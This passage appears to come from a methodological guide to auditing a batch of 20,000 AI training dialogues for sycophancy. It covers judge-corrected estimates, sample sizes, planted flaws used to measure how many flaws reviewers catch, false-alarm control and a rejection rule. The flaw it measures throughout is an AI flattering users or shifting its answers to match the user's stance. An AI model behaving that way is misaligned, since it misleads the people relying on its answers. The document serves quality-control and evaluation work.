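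The correction can make the estimate less precise, because a judge with many false alarms adds more noise than it removes. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's verdicts, in both places they appear, by the weight that minimizes the error. For this judge the weight is about 0.4. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 400 human verdicts and a true flaw rate of 5%.

| Judge | Human verdicts alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
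|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The weaker judge reduces the error about as much as 140 extra human readings would, and the better one cuts it nearly in half. Running a judge over 20,000 dialogues is usually cheap, so either may be worthwhile.

Both depend on blind review. If reviewers see the judge's labels and move towards them, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did, the differences between the two sets of labels shrink and the formula returns an estimate close to the judge's biased figure. The formula is also accurate only if the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss half of the sycophantic answers, the estimate comes out near 2.5%, and the developer still has to correct it for the reviewers' sensitivity.

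### An audit of 20,000 dialogues

The audit keeps the earlier limits of a 5% risk of rejecting a batch with a 1% flaw rate and a 10% risk of accepting a batch with a 5% flaw rate. Those limits are based on a judgement about how much harm sycophantic training data does, not on experimental results.

| Part | Reading | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 266 dialogues, two reviewers, four minutes each | 35.5 | Size from arithmetic, two reviewers from judgement |
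| Planted flaws | 40 dialogues, the same two reviewers | 5.3 | Evidence that detection varies widely, number from judgement |
| Paired prompts | 60 pairs, three minutes an answer | 6 | Judgement |
| Expert subset | 60 business plans from the sample, five minutes each | 5 | Judgement |
| Disagreements and flags | About 50 dialogues, a third reader, four minutes each | 3.3 | Judgement |

The audit takes about 55 hours, plus time to write the planted flaws, compared with 1,000 hours for one person to read the whole batch. The estimate of four minutes per dialogue includes time for the direct questions. Reviewers don't see the automated verdicts, and this choice has the best experimental support of any in the procedure.

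If reviewers caught every flaw, the plan would need 132 dialogues and would reject the batch if more than three were sycophantic. The two reviewers start with 132 dialogues and 20 planted flaws, and catch 10 of the planted flaws. Because they missed half, the developer extends the sample to 266 dialogues and plants 20 more flaws, of which they again catch 10. The extension is legitimate because the decision to extend depends on how many planted flaws the reviewers caught, not on how many flaws they found in the batch itself. Overall, they caught 20 of 40 planted flaws, a sensitivity of 50%, with an exact 95% interval of about 34% to 66%.

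With 266 dialogues and the same limit of three, a batch with a 5% flaw rate passes 9.9% of the time and one with a 1% flaw rate fails 4.6% of the time, so both risks are back within their limits. But if the true sensitivity is 34%, the bad batch passes about a third of the time. Reading 392 dialogues would guard against that, but if sensitivity is 50%, a good batch would then fail about 14% of the time. Planting more flaws is the better remedy, though it would take another 16 hours of reading. If 80 out of 160 were caught, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to about 42% to 58%.

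All these figures assume no false alarms. If the procedure wrongly counted even 1% of sound answers as sycophantic, it would reject a batch with a 1% flaw rate 56% of the time. Adding 40 known sound answers to the queue would do little to rule this out, because even if none were flagged, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 7.2%.

The rule for disagreements has to keep false alarms down instead. Any dialogue that either reviewer flags goes to a third reader who knows the specification well. She doesn't see who flagged it, how many did, or whether the flaw was planted, and only the flags she upholds count towards the limit. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound answers and the flaw rate is 5%, she gets about 25 false alarms, 7 real flaws and at least 20 planted ones. Planted flaws go through the same steps, so the 50% applies to the whole procedure rather than to one reviewer.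 When the dispute is about values, such as whether half a sentence of kindness counts as flattery, she refers it to whoever owns the specification. That person writes the answer into the guidelines, and the reviewers apply it to the dialogues they have already judged.

The planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the 50% catch rate is too high. If reviewers catch only 25% of the natural flaws, a batch with a 5% flaw rate passes 57% of the time. In the next audit, the auditor can partly correct for this by planting answers whose undeserved compliments were found with the paired prompts, instead of invented ones.

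The expert subset covers a different kind of error. An accountant reads 60 of the roughly 160 business plans in the sample, checks the sums and looks for omissions, but leaves tact to the specification. If she finds nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of business plans with such errors is 4.9%, assuming she misses none.

Suppose the third reader upholds five flags in the random sample. Five is more than three, so the developer rejects the batch. The observed rate is 1.9%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 50% gives an estimated flaw rate of 3.8%. The exact interval for 5 in 266 runs from 0.6% to 4.3%, which becomes 1.2% to 8.7% after the same correction. Including the uncertainty about sensitivity would widen it further. To find out what to change in the generator, the developer reads a hundred of the judge's flags and checks which paired prompts received different verdicts when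 the user's stance changed.
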